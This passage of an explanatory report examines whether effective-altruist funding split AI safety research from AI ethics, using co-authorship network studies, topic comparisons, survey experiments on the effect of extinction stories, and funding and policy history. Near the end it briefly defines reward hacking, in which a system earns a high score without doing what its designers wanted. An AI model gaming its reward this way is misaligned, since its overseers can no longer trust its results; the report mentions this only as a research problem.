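The funders leave outsiders few written reasons for their decisions. Someone who had built up an AI policy group with such donors' money reviewed five large AI safety funders and reported that they judged most governance applications informally, without written scoring criteria. The author showed the funders a draft before publishing and wrote that none of their corrections changed this conclusion. The author argued that grantmakers without formal criteria can favour whatever feels comfortable without noticing. If so, political discomfort could influence a decision even when staff sincerely deny it.

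Moskovitz also declined to give details of particular decisions because he expected critics to use any further information against him. Politics could still have affected some refusals, but the lack of detail does not make that more likely than the cost-effectiveness reasons the funders have given. Stronger evidence would have to come from the rejected applications and the evaluators' notes. Critics would have a much better case if fairness proposals had failed more often than safety proposals with similar expected benefits, and the notes mentioned political allies or reputation.

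## How separate are the two research communities?

AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together less often than expected by chance, but the two groups are not completely separate. The largest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026), found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, but about half the authors in its network had used the vocabulary of both. Researchers in both fields also write about many of the same problems.

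### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 authors

Roytburg and Miller, who had no outside funding, collected 102,329 papers published by twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning or AI in general, five cover language technology, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML (a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning). The collection lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, because the official records did not yet include those papers.

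Two filters then removed irrelevant papers. The first kept any paper that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". That left 11,831 papers, many of them about other subjects. In a test on hand-labelled examples, the safety list wrongly accepted 41% of the papers it should have rejected, and the ethics list 56%. The second filter used a language model to classify each paper, based on its title and abstract, by whether its main contribution belonged to either field. That left 6,442 papers. When two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, each agreed with at least 109.

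Roytburg and Miller labelled each remaining paper by its keywords. They found 2,874 papers with only safety terms, 2,959 with only ethics terms and 609 with both. They labelled each author the same way, using the keywords from all of that author's papers, and linked any two people who had written a paper together. They dropped everyone with a single paper, which cut the network from 20,690 authors to 4,564. Of these, 1,233 were safety authors, 1,003 ethics authors and 2,328, or 51%, mixed.

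The mixed label is weak evidence that someone works in both fields. "Explainability" was on the safety list and "transparency" was on the ethics list, so one paper about explaining a model's decisions could be enough to get its author labeled mixed. People who publish more also have more chances to use a word from the other list, which helps explain why only 18% of authors were mixed before Roytburg and Miller dropped those with one paper.

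### What the 83.1% counts

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of the links in their network joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. This share of same-group links is called homophily. Among links involving a safety author, 73.5% led to another safety author. The figure for ethics authors was 68.2%.

Under that definition, the three percentages agree only if the calculation used two groups of authors and not three. They imply that for every 100 links between the fields, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

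- Safety: 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- Overall: (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

This leaves no room for links to mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they handled them. They may have ignored all such links. If so, the 83.1% is probably based on a minority of the network's collaborations. If authors had equal numbers of links and chose partners regardless of field, 76% of all links would involve at least one mixed author.

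But it is hard to see how that method could have produced any links between the fields. Under Roytburg and Miller's definitions, safety authors have never written a paper containing an ethics term, and ethics authors have never written one containing a safety term. A safety author and an ethics author could not have written a paper together, because its keywords would count towards both authors' labels. Roytburg and Miller may therefore have assigned each mixed author to whichever field was closer. In that case, the 83.1% covers the whole network, but many of the "safety" and "ethics" authors had used terms from both lists.

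On either reading, chance alone would produce just over 50%. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to the same field is 0.551² + 0.449², or about 0.505. Using the numbers of links instead gives almost the same result. Treating mixed authors as a third group would lower the chance figure to about 38%, but that is the wrong comparison because the calculation used two groups.

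Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two randomized versions. In one they shuffled the labels among the authors, and in the other they rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same. The real network had significantly higher homophily than either version. Roytburg and Miller did not report what percentage the randomized networks produced, so readers cannot tell how much of the 83.1% to expect by chance.

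Some of the gap between 50% and 83.1% also comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled authors. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords push both towards the same label. Suppose two co-authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and every paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics. If each author takes the label of most of their papers, the two will match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%. Shuffling labels among authors does not correct for this, because it separates each label from the papers that produced it.

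Roytburg and Miller's second network avoids the problem. It links papers that share an author and labels each paper by its own text alone. In this network, 71.2% of links joined two papers from the same field, compared with about 52% by chance. Of the links from safety papers, 53.5% led to ethics papers and 46.5% to other safety papers. So people who write safety papers quite often write ethics papers too, though less often than if they chose subjects at random.

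Roytburg and Miller also measured how many co-author links separate one author from another. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, a real but modest difference. An earlier version of the paper gives the figures within each field, which were 23.6% for pairs of safety authors and 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

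### How much depends on a few people?

Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these chains ran through the best-connected people. The top 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

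The random networks had similar figures. With shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors were on 86.4% of the chains. A few prolific authors connect most of the others in this network, regardless of subject, so they would connect any two groups within it.

The comparison is similar without the best-connected authors. The table shows the share of chains that ran through the top 5% of authors.

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
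|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller's own numbers do not support their conclusion that the connection between the fields is extremely fragile and that its decline "far outpaces the decay in our null models" (the random networks). After they removed 200 authors, the share fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 in the random network with shuffled labels and 59 in the one with rewired links. They also emphasise that the share for the top 1% fell to zero after they removed 100 authors, but it also fell to zero in both random networks.

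Homophily gives better evidence that a few people matter. It rose from 83.1% to 85.8% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% when they removed 400. Well-connected authors seem to do more than their share of the work that crosses between the fields. A funder who wanted more of that work could start with them, though 400 people is not a small group, at almost 9% of the network.

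AI safety also relies on a few people to connect its own researchers, according to a smaller network analysis. Social-science doctoral students mapped 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and posted the results on a forum for safety researchers. More than 95% of authors belonged to one connected group. People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of the most central quarter. Many had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced more papers than any other institution but were less central than the leading universities.

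The students chose the papers by hand from reading lists and forums, to represent what safety researchers consider essential. One commenter thought the sample far too small and estimated that adding the publication lists of a few training programmes would bring it to 400 or 500 papers. The map has no ethics papers for comparison, so it cannot show how far apart the fields are. It does suggest that this kind of research normally depends on a few well-placed people, and not just at the boundary with ethics.

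### Whose safety research is in the network?

Roytburg and Miller defined safety broadly, including work on making any machine-learning model robust to unusual data, which engineers may want for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) counted only work on aligning, understanding and securing highly capable systems. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including 4,317 from Roytburg and Miller's collection.

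The other study classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their 1,882 safety papers as safety. It put most of the remaining safety papers in its categories for general machine learning or for the reliability and explanation of ordinary models. The 83.1% figure therefore measures the separation between AI ethics and a large area of technical research, much of which catastrophic-risk funders would not consider part of their field. Ethics could be more or less separate from the research these funders support.

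Silva and Oduro found a clear difference in where the two fields publish, though they did not study co-authorship. Only 63 of their 2,182 safety papers (2.9%) appeared at the three ethics conferences in their sample. Ethics researchers mostly published outside their own venues, with about two-thirds of the 4,226 ethics papers appearing at general conferences on machine learning or language technology. Safety researchers often attend these large conferences too.

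The fields also differ in what they count as evidence. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. Only 1% of the safety papers collected data from human participants, compared with 10% in ethics. Among the abstracts, 11% in safety mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% in ethics. Silva and Oduro did not count general references to catastrophe as harm to people, which lowers the safety figure.

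Silva and Oduro asked whether safety researchers treat racism as a safety problem. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this result is partly due to their classification rules, which sent most work on social bias to the ethics category. They also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety. In their view, safety researchers decide what counts as a catastrophe by who is harmed, not by how severe the harm is. The wording of abstracts can show that safety papers rarely discuss race, but it is much weaker evidence of the reason.

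These conference papers are also a poor guide to research on catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found only 28 that dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. They left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where safety researchers publish much of their work. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints too, so neither study provides much evidence about researchers who rarely submit to conferences.

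By Silva and Oduro's definition, the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook the number of ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller combined all six years in one network and did not report whether homophily was rising or falling. They defined safety more broadly, which must account for most of the safety papers in their network from the early years.

### Shared problems

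Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the two fields by topic rather than by co-authorship. Their 1,770 ethics papers came from AIES and FAccT. Of their 1,780 safety papers, 383 came from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), and the rest from laboratories and individual researchers. They therefore classified each paper by where they found it. A fairness paper at a general machine-learning conference would not be in the ethics collection, although Silva and Oduro's figures suggest that most ethics papers appear at such conferences.

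One of the two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories, first from the paper's own field and then from both fields. They found the overlap by looking for ethics papers that fitted safety categories on the second pass, and safety papers that fitted ethics categories. The results depend on one person's judgement, though the full list of papers and categories is public.

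They identified seven risks that both fields study:

- AI systems that people cannot interpret or explain
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others cannot reproduce
- weak governance
- a lack of openness about training data
- changes in data after a system has been trained
- malicious use

The two fields often study the same problem for different reasons. If a system's users start to differ from the people in its training data, safety researchers typically ask how much its performance drops, while ethics researchers tend to ask whether it becomes less fair. Ethics researchers want explanations of a system's behavior so that people can hold someone accountable after a failure, and safety researchers hope to use those explanations to prevent the failure.

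The remedies overlap too. Both fields try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, and both work on resistance to attacks, explaining models, the mathematics behind AI systems and better interaction between people and machines. Some methods remain almost exclusive to one field. Ethics researchers often involve affected people in designing a system, but safety researchers hardly ever do, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers that monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, as safety researchers do.

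They also found that the fields' language was becoming more alike. They used software to represent the meaning of each title and abstract as a list of numbers, then compared these lists year by year. The average similarity between safety and ethics papers rose over time, mostly because safety papers moved closer to the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers may have contributed to this by using AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. Even if the convergence is real, it does not mean the two groups have begun to work together.

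Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways in which researchers handle the division:

- **Radical confrontation:** they try to discredit the other side, for example by accusing its founders of bad intentions or dismissing its problems as trivial.
- **Disengagement:** they avoid the disagreement, often by saying that they would rather concentrate on technical work.
- **Compartmentalised coexistence:** they share a conference or project but divide the work so neatly that they never discuss how its parts affect each other.
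- **Critical bridging:** they state openly where they disagree and work together on particular problems that both sides care about.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging and think it is more practical to start from shared problems than from shared values. They accept that confrontation can be useful when a compromise would weaken the rules on AI. They did not count how many researchers behave in each way, so their study cannot show whether open hostility is common or just easy to notice.

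Some researchers reject the idea of two camps. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the choice between ethics and safety a "false binary" and argue that it can encourage the hostility it is supposed to describe. The large number of authors who publish in both fields gives them some support.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers, 77 of whom identified with more than one research area. The areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative, which do not correspond exactly to safety and ethics. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that aims to bring safety and ethics together, so their sample probably overrepresents people who are comfortable with both.

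### Do the fields read each other's work?

Researchers can influence each other without writing a paper together. An alignment researcher might read every FAccT paper on auditing and have no co-author who attends FAccT. The obvious way to measure this influence is to count how often safety papers cite ethics papers and vice versa, but there seems to be no published study that does this.

The closest work covers only part of the question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has a map of science that groups papers by their citations. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* used the map to find work on robustness, interpretability and learning from rewards, all safety topics. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* searched the map for terms connected with trustworthy AI. It found "safety" and "robustness"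 spread widely across AI research, whereas "transparency" and "privacy" were concentrated in fewer groups of papers. This shows where researchers use the words, but not whether those who study one subject cite those who study another.

Northeastern University's *Network and Semantics Analysis of the AI Ethics Field* maps citations within AI ethics alone. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compares AI as a whole with other disciplines from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, but modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. This suggests that AI researchers in general had moved away from the humanities, but it is not evidence about safety researchers in particular.

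Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship rather than citations. They argued that a shared paper is clear evidence of collaboration, while a citation is an imperfect sign of how a reader received the work. The students who mapped the 200 safety papers made the same choice for similar reasons. The concern about citations is especially relevant here because some ethics researchers cite safety papers to attack them. A useful citation study would have to separate criticism from use and account for the size of each field, since a larger field offers more papers to cite.

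### Separation without a known cause

These data sets show that the fields are separate, but they don't record who paid for the research, so they can't show whether funding caused the separation. Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on "separate conferences, funding streams, and academic departments", but they measured only co-authorship. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding among their open questions. A governance researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues said of the joint conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", but this is one person's impression of one event.

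The separation also has more ordinary explanations. People tend to work with nearby colleagues who have similar training. In research on human–AI teaming, another young field that draws on several disciplines, co-authorship was 70 times more likely within a subject area than across areas, and 967 times more likely within an institution. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers valued studies of human participants less than sociotechnical researchers did, and several interviewees said their supervisors or institutions had discouraged such work. Differences like these could keep safety and ethics researchers apart even if the same donors funded both.

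Roytburg and Miller's sample of papers begins in 2020, five years after the Future of Life Institute's first grants competition. This makes the influence of money harder to judge, because the sample can't show how much the two groups collaborated before the money arrived. A study that started earlier and recorded the funders each paper acknowledges could test whether researchers became less likely to work with the other field after receiving a grant. It would still miss some effects, such as students choosing safety over ethics because there were more jobs in it.

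## Did effective-altruist money split the field?

Effective-altruist money built many of the institutions that keep AI safety apart from AI ethics, but the two fields started separately, before the large grants. The evidence that the money took researchers or funding away from present harms is weak. Critics who say the money split the field make several claims that need to be tested separately: that it created a separate field, that it drew talent and attention from present harms, that it gave AI companies a flattering story about their products, and that it shaped policy.

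### The case against effective altruism

Gebru made the best-known version of the charge at the end of November 2022, a few weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The collapse wiped out the fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of effective altruism's largest donors. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* (2022), an essay for Wired, she argued that the movement had influenced the AI research agenda and encouraged a race to build harmful systems. Some of the wealthy people who funded safety research had also invested in AI companies. In her view, the research served their interests and neglected the marginalised groups AI was likely to hurt.

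Some donors to AI safety research also backed AI developers. Campos and Schiff report that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's lead donor, who became the company's first investor. Musk backed both safety research and OpenAI.

One commenter on an effective altruism forum thought Gebru was wrong to believe that investors' financial interests had captured the movement, but considered her agenda on environmental, social and economic harms worth exploring. Others in the movement had already made a complaint like hers when they objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. But a grant that speeds up AI development is a problem for both safety and ethics researchers, so it does not explain why the two groups separated.

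Gebru later turned from the money to the ideas behind it. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that people such as Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them each time became unmanageable. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their argument that much of the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes from that tradition remain widespread, and that developers use the language of safety to evade accountability. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that they also argue that billionaires' money drove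 AGI research. Silva and Oduro repeated the argument in November 2026 to explain why safety researchers seldom treat racism as a catastrophe.

Safety researchers have replied that the acronym combines quite different ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Bristow and colleagues, who collected both sides' grievances, add that Gebru and Torres acknowledge being unsure how many AI developers hold these beliefs. Bristow and colleagues also suggest separating the general concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, a distinction they take from the philosopher John Rawls, since someone can want AI to be safe and still reject the view that AGI is humanity's destiny.

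The history of an idea is also poor evidence of a grant's effects. For example, Fuxin Li received Future of Life Institute money in 2015 to predict the mistakes of image-recognition networks, and he could do that work without sharing any donor's hopes for a post-human future.

### Did the money create a separate field?

*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?* (Ahmed 2023) gives the most detailed account of how the money worked. Five researchers, who began tracking AI safety at Princeton in spring 2022, identified which research, fellowships and institutions donors were funding, then examined what the money produced. They found four main activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions with as much as $1 million to share among the winners. Some of the competitions took place at academic computer science conferences,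 which helped to bring AI safety into the mainstream.

Ahmed and colleagues' *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how these activities could bring someone into the field. A hypothetical computer science student who is interested in the ethical consequences of technology joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company. The researchers consider this path close to a real one. They also write that the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grantmaker, strengthened and expanded these communities with large grants in 2022, and that the communities continued after the fund dissolved.

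Ahmed asked whether their ideas could become an "epistemic monoculture" that crowds out other views. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had already called AI safety a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff attribute that criticism partly to the influence of the rationalists, a community centered on Yudkowsky's writings and the LessWrong forum that prefers to settle moral questions by systematic calculation. Lazar and Nelson argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) that the field's technical agenda could not answer the most important questions about advanced AI. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

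By contrast, *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed peer-reviewed papers and found safety research on a wide range of risks, many of them unrelated to human extinction. The disagreement is partly about whom to count, since the review covers academic papers, whereas Ahmed and colleagues studied forums, careers and prizes. A varied literature could therefore exist alongside a much more uniform community. Ahmed also noted that a growing number of newcomers had no connection with effective altruism, though they still had to pass through institutions that the movement had shaped. Even the research agenda she described included privacy and algorithmic bias, under "systemic safety".

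Ahmed and colleagues show convincingly that donors paid for much of what makes AI safety a distinct community. But because they started from what donors had funded, they could not show what would have happened without that money. Safety researchers might have joined existing university departments or remained a small group of hobbyists.

Universities may also have helped push out researchers worried about existential risk. Academic computer scientists long dismissed alignment as a fringe concern, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how these researchers built their own intellectual ecosystem. They escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths. On this account, the researchers had a reason to leave before they had much money, and donors later made it possible for them to stay away.

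### Which came first, the money or the division?

If the money split the field, signs of division should mostly appear after the large grants. The table sets the main events in order.

| Date | Money | Relations between the fields |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | A few private donors support MIRI | Safety research grows up mostly outside computer science departments; the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning meets in December 2014 |
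| 2015–2016 | Musk and Open Philanthropy fund the first large round of safety grants | Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo publish an early complaint about distraction |
| 2018–2019 | The Future of Life Institute helps sponsor AIES | Researchers from both fields share a conference; Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh write about bridging near-term and long-term concerns |
| December 2020 | Google funds its own AI ethics team | Google dismisses Gebru, the team's co-leader |
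| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund makes large grants, then dissolves after FTX goes bankrupt | Gebru publishes her essay in Wired |
| March 2023 | Other donors continue to fund AI safety | Ethics researchers criticise the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause |

The money cannot have split a single field in 2015, because research on AI risk and research on fairness had already begun separately. MIRI had worked on the dangers of advanced AI for almost a decade when fairness researchers held their first workshop, a month before Musk announced his gift. Still, Bo and colleagues write that both fields took formal shape only from the mid-2010s, just as the large grants arrived. Donors could have helped bring them together at that stage but mostly did not.

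Open complaints came after the funding. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, trace the worry about misdirected resources to a 2016 Nature article by Crawford and Calo. It appeared more than a year after Musk's gift, but also two years after *Superintelligence* widely publicized the subject, so Crawford and Calo may have been responding more to the publicity than to the grants.

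Some cooperation also followed the funding. Grantees of the Future of Life Institute helped run the AIES conference, which included papers on both alignment and algorithmic bias. This makes it hard to argue that each new grant pushed the fields further apart.

Gebru's departure from Google had nothing to do with effective-altruist grants. She says Google fired her for raising concerns about discrimination in its workplace, while the company said she had resigned. Her departure gave many ethics researchers a reason to distrust AI companies, and the donors then looked worse because they were close to those companies.

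The most public quarrel began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that it gave too much attention to speculative risks and ignored harms that the industry was already causing. Hostility was rising even though one of the largest donors had already disappeared. ChatGPT, released four months before the letter, had made AI a subject of general interest and given people more to gain from being heard. But the Future of Life Institute was built with Musk's money, and it might have had much less influence without its donors.

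### Did present harms lose people or funding?

According to Bristow and colleagues, some ethics researchers believe that the safety community has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Recruitment harms AI ethics only if the recruits would otherwise have worked on it. Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical student who begins with an interest in ethics, but without being recruited that student might have studied discrimination or gone into advertising software. They studied institutions and did not measure how many recruits would otherwise have worked on AI ethics.

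If Moskovitz and Tuna had never funded AI safety, they would more likely have spent the money on global health than on algorithmic audits, judging by the reasons Open Philanthropy gave for ending its criminal-justice programme. Their AI safety grants could therefore have taken money from malaria prevention and none from AI ethics. A university department or government with one budget for all AI research, however, may have to choose between AI safety and AI ethics.

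The leading ethics organisations did not find it harder to raise money during the publicity about extinction risk in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years and DAIR $1.1 million over two. This is about $443,000 and $550,000 a year, up from $114,000 and $333,000 under Ford's 2021 grants to them. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have begun considering these before the pause letter. The money might also have grown even faster without the talk of extinction.

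An AI governance researcher, whose own work was closer to safety than to ethics, also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to test whether interest in existential risk affected interest in AI ethics. In a model that tried to allow for general interest in AI, searches for most ethics organisations and advocates showed no clear change when searches about existential risk rose. Searches for copyright fell, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose. The researcher conceded that the model left out other possible causes and that the evidence was weak.

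### Do stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim directly. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom could take part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome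 was within ten years and how much it would matter.

The stories about extinction had the expected effect on fear of extinction. They raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk stories | Adjusted P value |
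|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few are likely to look significant by chance, so they adjusted the P values. Only one result in the table is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm.

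The best evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and asked each person to rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random. Its unadjusted result implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42 points but not a small distracting effect.

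Participants in all groups also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports broadly similar results from a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. If extinction stories are diverting attention from present harms, they do not seem to be doing so by persuading the public.

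### Why public concern does not settle the question of budgets

A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about discrimination, but when a budget is fixed, spending more on one problem leaves less for others. Suppose a research agency spends $60 million on present harms and $40 million on catastrophic risks, and its director becomes more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about anything else. The director might still move $20 million to catastrophic risks, which would cut funding for present harms by a third. Hoes and Gilardi's scales would show no distraction, because the director's concern about present harms had not changed.

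The few foundation officers, civil servants and editors who control most of the money and attention also differ from the people in the experiments. They hear about AI risk for years from colleagues and advisers, rather than from five headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of AI's risks, treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

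Greater concern about AI could also enlarge the total budget, and both fields could gain. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's results to argue that worries about AI usually reinforce each other. The results are consistent with that claim, but they do not show that it holds for spending, and they do not refute the critics either. A proper test would compare budgets before and after 2023 for funders who support both kinds of work.

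### Did the money give companies a flattering story?

AI companies can benefit from talk of extinction because it makes their products sound powerful. Bristow and colleagues add that it can attract investors and recruits, turn attention from copyright and surveillance to the distant future, and encourage complicated rules that large companies can afford but small competitors cannot. They also think well-meaning academics can serve these interests without intending to. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly complains that companies' constant promises of imminent AGI skew debates about what AI is already doing to society. An essay in Scientific American accused the companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

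AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, argues in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) that longtermism might suit investors because longtermists concentrate on risks that cost a company nothing in the near term. The paper reasons that the company keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and that profits no longer matter if it doesn't, because everyone may be dead. Meanwhile, the company can point to its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid answering for discrimination or environmental damage.

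This description fits worries that never lead to regulation, but it fits actual safety proposals less well. The Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have stopped the most advanced companies from training their next models. Mandatory testing also costs money before any catastrophe occurs.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, discusses whether talk of extinction caused the effects that critics attribute to it. It offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the investment boom then made more people worry about extinction. It also mentions that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. OpenAI's restrictive agreements seem to have discouraged discussion of all kinds of harm, which one would not expect from a company using extinction as a distraction.

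Even if the story helps companies, effective-altruist donors may not be responsible for it. OpenAI and DeepMind had their own reasons to describe AGI as imminent and their own money to promote that view. Donors plausibly contributed by funding some of the research and advocacy that made concern about the danger respectable, but none of these critics measures that contribution.

### Did the money shape policy?

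The evidence of influence is better for policy than for the other claims. Müller and Spielkamp cite Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship, which placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich was one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Silva and Oduro add that the safety community's idea of catastrophe has influenced AI companies' frameworks for managing severe risks.

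Katz's placement shows access to the senator, but not that Katz changed anything the senator did. Influence over one policy also does not show that present harms got less attention as a result. Ahmed thought President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was more specific about advanced models than about known social harms, for which it called vaguely for "standards" and "guidelines". But the order also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

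The critics have a stronger example in the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with current harms. That division of work is reasonable if someone does deal with current harms. Before the summit, Lazar and Nelson had noted that AI companies were supposedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from their current products.

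Brauner and Chan argued in TIME that governments could avoid much of the conflict between present harms and catastrophic risk by choosing policies that address both, such as independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions. Attention to catastrophic risk therefore need not come at the expense of present harms, but officials with limited time may not choose such policies.

### Other reasons for the division

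Money is one of several explanations for the split, and some of the others would have kept the fields apart even without it. The fields have different intellectual backgrounds. AI ethics drew on critical theory, the social study of science and research on biased algorithms, whereas alignment has roots in mid-twentieth-century control theory. Roytburg and Miller describe how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned philosophers' worries about AGI into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Regardless of who funded the work, a sociologist who studies policing could have contributed little to that problem as the paper framed it.

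Companies have also influenced what both groups can say. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who argue that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" constrain mainstream computer science. Some ethics researchers suffered professionally for criticising companies that now invest heavily in alignment. They could easily resent alignment researchers for this even if no philanthropist had been involved.

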